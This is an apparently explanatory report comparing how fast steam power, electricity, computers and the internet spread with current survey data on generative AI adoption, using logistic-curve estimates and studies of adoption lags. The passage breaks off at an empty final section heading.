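# Will advanced technologies be adopted faster than steam, electricity and computers were, and what should "crazy fast" mean in a forecast?

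## What is a general-purpose technology, and what does it mean to adopt one?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists put these technologies in their own category because a handful of them appear to have driven whole eras of growth, and because that growth tended to come long after the invention. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. They disagree about whether it will spread through the economy at the old pace or much faster, partly because they use the word "adoption" for several different things.

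### The definition, with electricity as the example

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology goes back to a 1995 article by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) lists its three criteria as pervasiveness (the technology spreads to most sectors), improvement (it gets better over time, which keeps lowering its users' costs) and innovation spawning (it makes new products and processes easier to invent).

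Electricity meets all of them. Manufacturers in fifteen American industries, from printing to rubber, switched to electric motors during the same few decades. The price of power fell. Electricity also made possible processes that steam could not have driven. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists hydrogen production by electrolysis, arc furnaces that melt scrap steel, and computer chip fabrication.

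Baily and colleagues show why the criteria matter for growth by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power. Cheap bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, and output per hour grew faster while firms were installing them. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher than it would otherwise have been, but went back to growing at its earlier rate. The dynamo raised growth repeatedly, because engineers kept improving it and factory owners kept finding new uses for it. Better motors make new machines worth designing, and the new machines create demand for better motors. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, treat this loop between the industries that make a technology and those that use it as the defining feature of a general-purpose technology.

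Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each criterion to some extent. They find no clear winner between electricity and information technology, because electricity spread more widely but computers improved much more, with prices falling at least a hundred times as fast. Whether AI qualifies is therefore a judgement. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it does, but note that it could instead be a continuation of the computer revolution. Baily and colleagues, who look only at generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), conclude that it qualifies. Classifying AI either way doesn't determine how fast it will spread, since the technologies already classed as general-purpose spread at quite different speeds.

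### From invention to diffusion

In the 1930s the economist Joseph Schumpeter split technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) illustrates these stages with nuclear power. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible. The innovation, or first usable product, came sixteen years later, when the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity. Diffusion took the next four decades, by the end of which more than a hundred American reactors supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

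A wait of that length between invention and product is ordinary. Grubler reports that it typically lasted fifteen to forty years across several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries. Many inventions never become products. Nineteenth-century Americans registered over a thousand patents on devices to stop steam locomotives from throwing sparks and starting fires, but none solved the problem. It ended only when railways bought diesel and electric engines.

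Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply these terms to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "invention" to mean new methods such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and "innovation" to mean the products that companies build on those methods. They distinguish adoption, the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider process by which the level of adoption rises. Diffusion can require firms to reorganise, and laws and habits to change. A company can adopt a chatbot in an afternoon but may need years to reorganise its work around it, and diffusion through an economy involves many companies.

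In this report, a technology's arrival is the point when it first works well enough for practical use. For nuclear power, that was the opening of the Shippingport plant. Arrivals can be hard to date, and the date chosen changes how long a transition appears to have taken. Thomas Edison opened a large central power station in New York in 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when electric motors supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Counting from 1894 instead of 1882 makes the transition twelve years shorter.

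People who argue about the speed of technological change therefore often fail to separate two questions, how soon new technologies will arrive and how fast they will spread once they exist. Either process could speed up without the other. Grubler thought it possible that no single technology was spreading faster than its predecessors had, but that society was still changing faster because many more technologies were in use at once.

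AI is relevant to both questions, in different ways. It already exists as a technology, and the open question is how fast firms and households will take it up and how much they will do with it. But people also hope that AI will help to invent other things, such as new drugs, capable robots, or molecular manufacturing, a still hypothetical way of building objects by putting molecules together one at a time. Baily and colleagues call a technology that helps people invent other things an "invention of a method of invention". Their main example is the compound microscope, which made research more productive, and they argue that generative AI is another.

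The two roles are easy to confuse. Suppose that every pharmaceutical laboratory adopts AI within two years and that its chemists then find promising molecules in weeks. Researchers still have to test those molecules on patients, regulators have to approve them, and doctors have to start prescribing them. The laboratories would have adopted AI very quickly, but new drugs might still reach patients at about the old pace. Forecasters' main disagreements include how much AI could also shorten these later steps.

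### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as fewer non-users remain. Plotted against time, the share of adopters forms a stretched letter S. The classic demonstration is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of how farmers in different parts of the United States took up a new kind of seed. Griliches fitted a curve to each state and crop district and described the differences among them with a few numbers. Griliches (1960) identified these as the date adoption begins, how fast it rises and the level at which it stops, and reported the same shape for farm machinery and for doctors' use of new drugs.

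*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) sorts explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve into two groups. In the first, people learn from those who have already adopted, much as they catch a disease from the infected. Adoption is slow at the start because there are few users to learn from, and slows again at the end because few people are left to learn. In the second, firms differ in size, skills and needs, so the technology becomes profitable for some long before others. As it gets cheaper, a few firms adopt first, then the large middle group, then the rest.

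The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is the level of adoption at time t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption is half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Adoption reaches 10% of L when the exponential term equals 9, which happens ln(9)/k years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% when the term equals 1/9, ln(9)/k years after the midpoint. The main part of the rise, from 10% to 90%, therefore takes 2 × ln(9)/k, or ln(81)/k, years. Since ln(81) is about 4.39, a k of 0.44 a year gives about ten years.

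Near the bottom of the curve, growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of ln(2)/k. At k = 0.44, the number of users doubles about every nineteen months. Even with this fast early growth, adoption takes more than five years to go from 1% of its ceiling to 10%, and about ten to go from 1% to half.

*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) fitted this curve to national records for 112 technologies. The results show roughly what counts as a high or low k.

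| k per year | Early doubling time | From 1% to 10% of ceiling | From 10% to 90% of ceiling | Where this k occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.9 years | 24 years | 44 years | Greene and colleagues' oldest technology, on sale from 1743 |
| 0.16 | 4.3 years | 15 years | 27.5 years | The median of their data |
| 0.44 | 1.6 years | 5.4 years | 10 years | The worked example above |
| 0.61 | 1.1 years | 3.9 years | 7.2 years | Their newest technology, on sale from 2011 |
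| 1.00 | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.4 years | The steepest curve they allowed |

On this evidence, individual newer technologies do spread faster than older ones, contrary to what Grubler had thought possible. But Greene and colleagues discarded every fit with k above 1 as potentially implausible, so their results could not include a technology that went from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in under 4.4 years. They also kept only the series that the logistic curve fitted closely, fewer than a third of the total, and their records cover only technologies that reached the market. The median is therefore a poor guide to how fast the fastest technologies could spread, though it is a fair guide to how successful ones usually have.

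The ceiling is hard to estimate from early figures, because a product that will eventually reach a tenth of households can spread just as fast in its first years as one that will reach nine-tenths. The ceiling also depends on what one counts. Cars took only twelve years to replace horses in the United States, by Grubler's 10-to-90% measure. But the number of cars went on growing for decades afterwards, because people began to use them for commuting from new suburbs and for long journeys that they had once made by train. "Cars as a share of road transport" and "cars per person" are both reasonable measures of adoption, but the first levelled off decades before the second.

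### Users, hours and output

Adoption curves normally track the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, not how much they use it or what they gain from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, covers all three. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

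Economists call how much adopters use a technology the intensity of use. It has no natural ceiling. A household gets its first electrical connection once, but it can use more electricity every year after that. This is probably why, in earlier work that Fink and colleagues review, the S-curve stopped fitting the data once researchers took intensity into account. In Fink and colleagues' own study of 31 technologies in 139 countries, the adoption lag, or the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country, fell from about 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to about 15 for those from after 2000. But developing economies still use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although the gap shows signs of narrowing for the most recent ones.

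Productivity can lag further behind. When factory owners first bought electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, they mostly put them where the steam engine had been. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes a Connecticut textile mill where a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the overhead shafts and belts of the old system. The mill had adopted electricity, but its looms ran much as before. Larger gains came when manufacturers gave machines their own motors and arranged the factory floor to suit the work instead of the shafts. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards, so the faster growth came more than three decades after the first motors were installed. The timing alone cannot prove that electricity was the cause, but the engineers and factory owners whose accounts Devine collected linked the switch to better-organised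 factories and higher output. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the same history to make sense of why a wave of innovations in microelectronics had barely raised measured productivity in the 1980s.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the delay to what economists call co-invention: the new procedures, job descriptions and software that each adopter has to work out before it benefits from the technology. The work is expensive, and little of it shows up as output at the time. They cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in which firms' measured productivity fell in the years just after they invested in information technology and rose only later, a path known as the productivity J-curve. The later rise is not guaranteed. A count of adopters would include all the American hospitals that installed electronic medical records, but these hospitals generally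 waited several years for any savings, and those in places with few health-technology workers to hire still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years later.

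## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take?

Steam power took more than a century to visibly raise productivity across an economy, electricity about forty years, and the computer about fifty. Steam was slow because early engines were too weak, heavy and wasteful for most jobs. Early electric motors worked well, but they went into factories designed for steam. Records from many countries suggest that later inventions have spread around the world faster, although the size of the speed-up depends a good deal on which inventions are counted and from what date.

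### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It burned so much fuel that it was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Its back-and-forth motion suited a pump but could not turn a grindstone or a saw. Some early factory owners solved this by using the engine to pump water uphill and letting the water run down over a wheel that drove their machines.

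James Watt's engines, later in the eighteenth century, used much less coal and could turn a shaft smoothly, but they were still too heavy for a vehicle. Locomotives needed the smaller engines that high-pressure steam made possible. The first locomotives and steamships date from the early 1800s, about a hundred years after Newcomen's engine. A steam engine heavy enough to pull a plough damaged the soil, so farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen. It took the tractor, with its lighter internal combustion engine, to replace the horses.

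In the meantime, steam had created more work for horses. The American agricultural census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and noted that railways tended to raise both their number and their value. Trains carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them from the station to the farm or shop, so more rail traffic meant more carting. The number of horses replaced would therefore have been a misleading measure of steam's progress in 1860.

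The effect on productivity came late too. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that used it first were a small part of the economy. A technology's effect on national productivity is roughly its users' share of output multiplied by their own productivity gain. As an illustration, if steam-using industries produced 3% of output and steam made them 20% more productive, the whole economy would gain 0.6%. Over twenty years, that is 0.03% a year, too little to notice. The same calculation applies to any technology that starts in a small part of the economy.

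### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

According to Devine, manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883, a year after Edison began selling power. By 1885 they could buy reliable motors of more than one horsepower. In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. The share reached 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

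A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through the first and last of those figures has a k of about 0.14 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years, a little longer than the median of 27.5 years in Greene and colleagues' data. Factory electrification was therefore not unusually slow once it had begun to spread. But it took seventeen years after Edison's first power station to reach even 5%, and the large productivity gains came near the end of the curve.

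In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and friction could consume between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

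The owners of the Connecticut mill with 1,200 looms on one motor had replaced the engine and kept everything else. From the 1890s, other manufacturers went further and adopted what engineers called group drive. They gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off one department while another worked overtime. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But the fuel or electricity for driving machinery made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

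Unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor, brought much larger benefits, few of which involved energy. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could run where the shafts had been. Workshops became brighter and cleaner, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a firm could add a new wing without rehanging any shafting. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that buildings became cheaper, since a single-storey factory with no shafting to support could have lighter walls.

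Engineers therefore knew what unit drive could do by 1901, but it did not become the usual method until the 1920s. Devine's evidence points to several obstacles:

- Each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.
- Toolmakers still designed their machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors.
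- The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current, and engineers had no practical way to vary their speed. This mattered less once factories bought specialised machines that each did one job.
- Many factories had to generate their own electricity. In 1909 such plants powered 64% of the motor capacity in manufacturing. Ten years later utilities powered 57% of it, after steam turbines and larger networks had made their electricity cheaper.

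David (1990) attributed the slow spread of electricity mainly to the factories that already existed. Owners had no reason to scrap a plant that still worked, even if a new electric one would have been better. Suppose an old steam-driven plant costs $100,000 a year to run and its owner paid for it long ago. An electric plant with the same output would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year for the building and machines, so the owner saves $10,000 a year by keeping the old plant. A newcomer has to pay for a building and machines either way. If those cost $25,000 a year for a steam-driven plant, the newcomer would choose electricity, at a total of $110,000 a year rather than $125,000.

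If David was right, electrification could not go much faster than manufacturers wore out old factories or built new ones. Devine's history fits this, since utilities found it much easier to sell power to firms putting up new buildings than to firms with their own generators. Some old plants lasted a very long time, including a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

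The investment boom of the 1920s gave many firms the chance to build new factories. David and Wright estimate that American manufacturers' output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and electrification is an obvious candidate.

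It was not the only one, though. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s American industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. British manufacturers electrified later but faster, and had about caught up with the Americans by the end of the 1930s. Yet their productivity growth rose by less than in America, from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attribute the faster electrification to Britain's position as a follower, which could copy a developed system without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. They attribute the smaller gain partly to the labour market and to weaker schooling and training.

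### Why productivity can fall before it rises

The three slow decades before 1919 may also have looked worse in the statistics than they were, because of the accounting problem behind Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's productivity J-curve. A firm's spending on co-invention is an investment, since it pays off over many years, but national accounts mostly don't count it as one. They include the cost immediately but leave out the asset the firm has bought.

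If a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year, and ten of them instead spend three years working out how to use a new technology, statisticians record 90 units a year from 100 workers, a 10% fall in productivity. They don't count the thirty worker-years' worth of know-how the firm has also produced. When the ten return to their old jobs, the firm makes 115 units a year, and recorded productivity jumps by 28%. That overstates the improvement, partly because the starting figure was too low and partly because some of the extra output is a return on the know-how, which the statistics never counted as capital.

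The J-curve explains how a useful technology can look useless for years. But measured productivity also falls when firms waste money reorganising around a useless technology, so nobody can tell from the fall alone whether a rise will follow.

Economists have other explanations for a slow start. David and Wright's list includes old machines and skills that lose their value, users who have to wait for the technology to improve, and the risk of adopting too early. American manufacturing before 1919 is compatible with most of them. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half over the next ten years. That could mean firms had been investing well ahead of the returns. But we would also expect this pattern if many factories were running steam and electric equipment side by side, as David and Wright say they often did.

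### Computers

Engineers built the first general-purpose electronic computers in the 1940s, and businesses began to buy them in the 1950s. Personal computers depended on the microprocessor, which Intel introduced around 1970. In the late 1980s the economist Robert Solow observed that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

David thought people were expecting results too soon. In 1900, he pointed out, Edison's light bulb and first power stations were about twenty years old, and electric motors drove only about 5% of factory machinery. In 1990, Intel's first memory chips and microprocessors were also about twenty years old. David and Wright later reported that computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and 18% in 1992. When Solow made his remark, then,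 computers had spread about as far in the economy as electric motors had in factories in 1900, so the calculation for early steam applies to them too.

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, roughly fifty years after the first computers and twenty-five after the microprocessor, and stayed high for about a decade. Early computers were expensive and scarce, and even a cheap personal computer was a general-purpose machine that each business had to adapt to its own tasks. Still, Kishtainy reports that the gains from information technology came faster and were larger than those from early steam.

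| | Steam | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical device | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1882, Edison's New York power station | 1940s; microprocessor around 1970 |
| Wide use | Ships and railways from the early 1800s | Over half of US factory drive by 1919 | About 18% of US equipment services by 1992 |
| Visible productivity gain | After 1830, in Britain | 1920s | Mid-1990s |
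| Years from device to gain | About 120 | About 40 | About 50, or 25 from the microprocessor |
| Main causes of delay | Weak, heavy and wasteful engines | Existing factories, costly power, unsuitable machine tools | High early prices, then adapting general machines to particular tasks |

David's parallel between the dynamo and the computer held up fairly well, since productivity rose within a few years. But David and Wright warned in 1999 against using it to forecast, because two curves can resemble each other by coincidence and the spread of a technology depends on policies and business decisions that nobody has made yet. They thought the dynamo's history explained why it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not whether a surge in productivity had to come or when it would.

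### Have the lags become shorter?

Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, and the intervals in the table do not get steadily shorter. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones faster. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average at 47 years and covered technologies in transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. In that draft, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, compared with only 18% for differences between countries. Adoption sped up throughout the period, so the speed-up began long before digital technology or post-war globalisation.

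Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. There were no records of when each country first used each technology, so they inferred the dates from later use, such as the number of telephones or the tonnage of ships. In their model, use climbs steeply just after a technology arrives in a country and then settles onto a steadier path, so a curve that is still bending sharply means the technology arrived recently. They got plausible and precise estimates for only 65% of the country-technology pairs, and a few of those put a technology's arrival slightly before its invention.

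Fink and colleagues used almost the same method on a newer set of 31 technologies. The two studies agree closely where they overlap.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 119 years |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
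| Solar power | 1954 | not included | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | not included | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | not included | 2 |

Comin and Mestieri found that each later year of invention shortened a technology's adoption lag by about 0.76% in Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and 1.06% elsewhere. At those rates, the lag halves for technologies invented about 91 years later in the West and 65 years later elsewhere. On the fitted trend, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach any other. One invented in 1983 took about 11 and 14 years, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 42 years to about three.

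Comin and Mestieri found that once non-Western countries have a technology, they lag further behind Western ones in how intensively they use it if the technology is newer. Their trend, which allows for differences in income, puts non-Western use at about 55% of the Western average for a technology invented in 1820, but only about 24% for one invented in 1983. Invention date explains only about a tenth of the variation, but the direction of the trend held up when they changed their assumptions. They estimate that changes in when countries adopt technologies and how intensively they use them can together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

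*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives an example of a country that used a technology early and still fell behind. The Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904. But Russia had few electrical firms and little generating capacity, and its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia's forces benefited much less from electricity than Britain's did.

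*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that countries' levels of use have converged by about 4% a year within a typical technology, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. This result and the finding on intensity can both be true, despite their apparent conflict. Latecomers may close much of the initial gap quickly, because they start from almost nothing, and then settle at a level well below that of the leaders.

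### Which technologies, and counted from when?

The downward trend in lags is too consistent to be an accident of one dataset, but its steepness depends on researchers' choices, most obviously their choice of invention dates. Fink and colleagues date solar power from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell that was far too expensive for power stations. They date 4G from 2009, when a network opened to paying customers in Norway. The solar lag therefore includes decades of development that the 4G lag leaves out. They date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting from around 1900, when Americans were already driving electric cars, would roughly triple the lag.

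Comin and Mestieri's dates raise the same problem. They date the internet from 1983, which gives it an average lag of six years. Dating it from 1969, when its forerunner, the ARPANET, went into operation, would make the lag twenty years. They date steamships from 1788, and counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 instead would add 76 years to what could be called the lag for steam. In both studies, the newest technologies tend to have start dates close to their commercial launch, which makes the trend look steeper, though none of the dates is wrong.

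The average lag also depends on which technologies are counted. The 13 technologies in Fink and colleagues' table that date from 1950 or later have an average lag of about 17 years, weighted by number of countries. Without solar power, wind power and electric cars, the average falls to 11 years. The study's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies from after 2000, but this does not match its table, which has only two such technologies, 3G with a lag of seven years and 4G with a lag of two.

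Those mobile networks also account for the most dramatic result in the study. Lags shrank by about 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% for those invented afterward. The later group consists entirely of 2G, 3G and 4G, which are three versions of one system, and operators could put much of the new equipment on masts they already had. The signs that poorer countries are catching up in intensity of use also come from these three technologies, but for these the researchers counted the people who live within reach of a signal, which is a poor measure of how much anyone uses it.

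Such comparisons also favor recent technologies because they leave out countries that have yet to adopt them. Fink and colleagues' data end in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G. By Comin and Mestieri's estimates, no more than about a tenth of the countries in their electricity sample had adopted it by 1896, 14 years after Edison's power station opened. A similar study of electricity that year would have found a very short average lag because it would have counted only those early adopters.

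The slower estimate of the speed-up, in which adoption lags halve every 65 to 90 years, is safer because it rests on many technologies and two centuries of data. But it covers only how soon a technology reaches a country. Surveys of computer and internet users measure how those technologies spread among people once they arrive. Neither the estimate nor the surveys measure how long firms take to reorganise around a technology. In American factories, that took most of the four decades between Edison's power station and the gains of the 1920s.

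## Is AI being adopted faster than computers and the internet were?

Generative AI has spread through American workplaces much faster than the personal computer did. Whether it has also spread faster than the internet depends on when you start counting. But most people who use it at work use it for only a small part of the week, and economists have so far found few clear effects on productivity or employment.

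### How many people and firms use AI?

The survey best suited to historical comparison comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Every quarter they ask about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they explain that they modelled the wording on a question about computers first used in a government survey in 1984. Their respondents come from an online panel, which could attract people unusually keen on technology. But their figure for ChatGPT use, 29% of working-age adults, was close to the 27% that the Pew Research Center had found about six months earlier. Pew had recruited people from a list of postal addresses and included some without internet access.

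Their continuing series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, starts at 33% of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024, dips to 31% in the next, then rises every quarter to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, covers use for any purpose and rises from 45% to 62% over the same period. Gallup's estimate of work use is a little higher. Half of the 23,717 employees it surveyed in February 2026 used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* includes a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues in which work use recently fell.

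The Census Bureau surveys firms instead of workers. It contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks and gets about 20,000 replies. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple jobs such as drafting emails. It then changed the question to cover any business function. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that under the old wording, adoption rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. Under the new wording, it rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% by October 2026. The change of wording probably explains most of the jump from 10% to 17%. Treating the two series as one would overstate the speed of adoption, but the rise of seven points in eleven months under the new wording is still rapid.

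Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% of those with four or fewer used AI. About 40% of information-sector firms used it, compared with 14% of retailers.

Workers' answers and firms' answers differ so much because they measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from the end of 2025, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used it. A town might have a factory of 91 people, 40 of whom use AI, and nine one-person shops that do not use it. Then 10% of the town's firms would use AI, but 40% of its workers would use it and 91% would work for a firm that does.

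But firm size explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the Census Bureau's data by employment, which raised the share from 18% to only 32%, less than a quarter of the way to 78%. The remaining difference probably comes from who answers and what they count. The 78% comes from senior executives, who, Allen suggests, may feel pressure to report using AI. Respondents to the Census survey may still think the question is only about substantial uses.

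Workers use AI less in Europe than in the United States. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a survey in which Bick and his co-authors asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same questions in January and February 2026. In the United States 43% used AI for their jobs, compared with 36% in Britain and 26% in Italy. The gap in working time was wider. The share of all working hours that Americans spent using AI was about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy. An official survey of 157,000 European firms in 2025 found that an average of 20% used at least one AI technology, with more than 35% doing so in Denmark, Finland and Sweden but less than 10% in six countries, including Poland and Greece. The gap between the leading countries and the rest has tended to widen since 2023.

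Evidence from poorer countries is thinner, but the gaps look larger. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares each country's share of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of that population, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. These figures cover one company's product, and people in some countries may prefer a rival. Still, they are consistent with the gap Comin and Mestieri found in how intensively countries used earlier inventions.

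### Counting from GPT-2 or from ChatGPT

To compare how fast AI, the personal computer and the internet were adopted, researchers have to decide when each began. Esposito and Zhang count from what they call the first usable product. They start personal computers in 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale, and the internet in 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic. They start AI in February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product instead. They also use 1995 for the internet, but they start personal computers with the IBM PC in 1981 and AI with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

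| Share of US workers using it for their job | Years from first usable product | Years from first mass-market product |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI: 45% in 2026 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Internet: 42% in 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| Personal computer: 25% in 1984 | 7 | 3 |
| Personal computer: 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |

AI has been adopted much faster than the personal computer was, whether we count from GPT-2 or from ChatGPT. The comparison with the internet depends heavily on which starting date we use. AI took about as long as the internet to reach a little over 40% of workers if we count from GPT-2, but only a little more than half as long if we count from ChatGPT. The internet had reached roughly 20% of workers three and a half years after its own commercial opening, judging by the surveys before and after that date.

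The internet does relatively well in the first column because its start date is the same in both. Universities were using it long before 1995, so Esposito and Zhang in effect compare an early version of AI with the mass-market version of the internet. If the internet's start date were moved back four years, about as far as the other two move, it would have taken ten years to reach 42%, and AI would be ahead on both counts.

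GPT-2's release is also a doubtful date for AI's arrival. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that language models from before about 2020 were too weak to count. Measured from GPT-3's release in 2020, AI took about six years to reach 45% of workers. The mass-market dates are also partly subjective. Bick and colleagues chose the IBM PC because it was the first computer to sell over a million units, but they disclose that they relied partly on ChatGPT's answers about which products to pick.

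Using those dates, they concluded in 2024 that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the personal computer had, with 27% of workers using AI after two years and 25% using computers after three. That conclusion is out of date because they have since revised the AI estimates from the same surveys to between 31% and 33%, and the share of workers using AI has risen by at least another twelve points. Computer use took five years, from 1984 to 1989, to rise by twelve points.

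We can compare how fast technologies spread, without deciding when each one began, by using the steepness of the adoption curve, k in the logistic formula. If the ceiling is 100% of workers in each case, k was about 0.10 a year for computers between 1984 and 1993 and 0.33 for the internet between 1997 and 2001. For AI it was 0.29 between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, or 0.40 if we start a quarter later, at the dip. AI is spreading at work about as steeply as the internet did, and three or four times as steeply as the computer. At these rates, AI would take eleven to fifteen years to go from 10% to 90% of workers. But it reached the first third of workers much faster than these rates imply, so a single logistic curve describes its adoption poorly.

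The internet figure is also uncertain. Work use rose from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001, and was again 42% in 2003. This pattern may partly reflect differences between surveys. The internet may also have quickly reached most of the people whose jobs then had a use for it. If AI has a similar limit at work, growth could slow well before everyone uses it.

Outside work, AI's lead is clearer. About 62% of working-age Americans were using AI for some purpose three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet took about seven years to reach 60% of Americans, though that figure includes children and pensioners, so it understates use among working-age people. Personal computers took 22 years to reach 70%.

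Students adopted AI faster still. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that 82.5% of students at Middlebury College in Vermont were using it for their studies about two years after ChatGPT's release. They point out that students could use it for free on devices they already owned, and that one chatbot did the work of several services, from grammar checkers to homework help. But more than a quarter of those users used it only a few times a semester.

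### How much do people use it?

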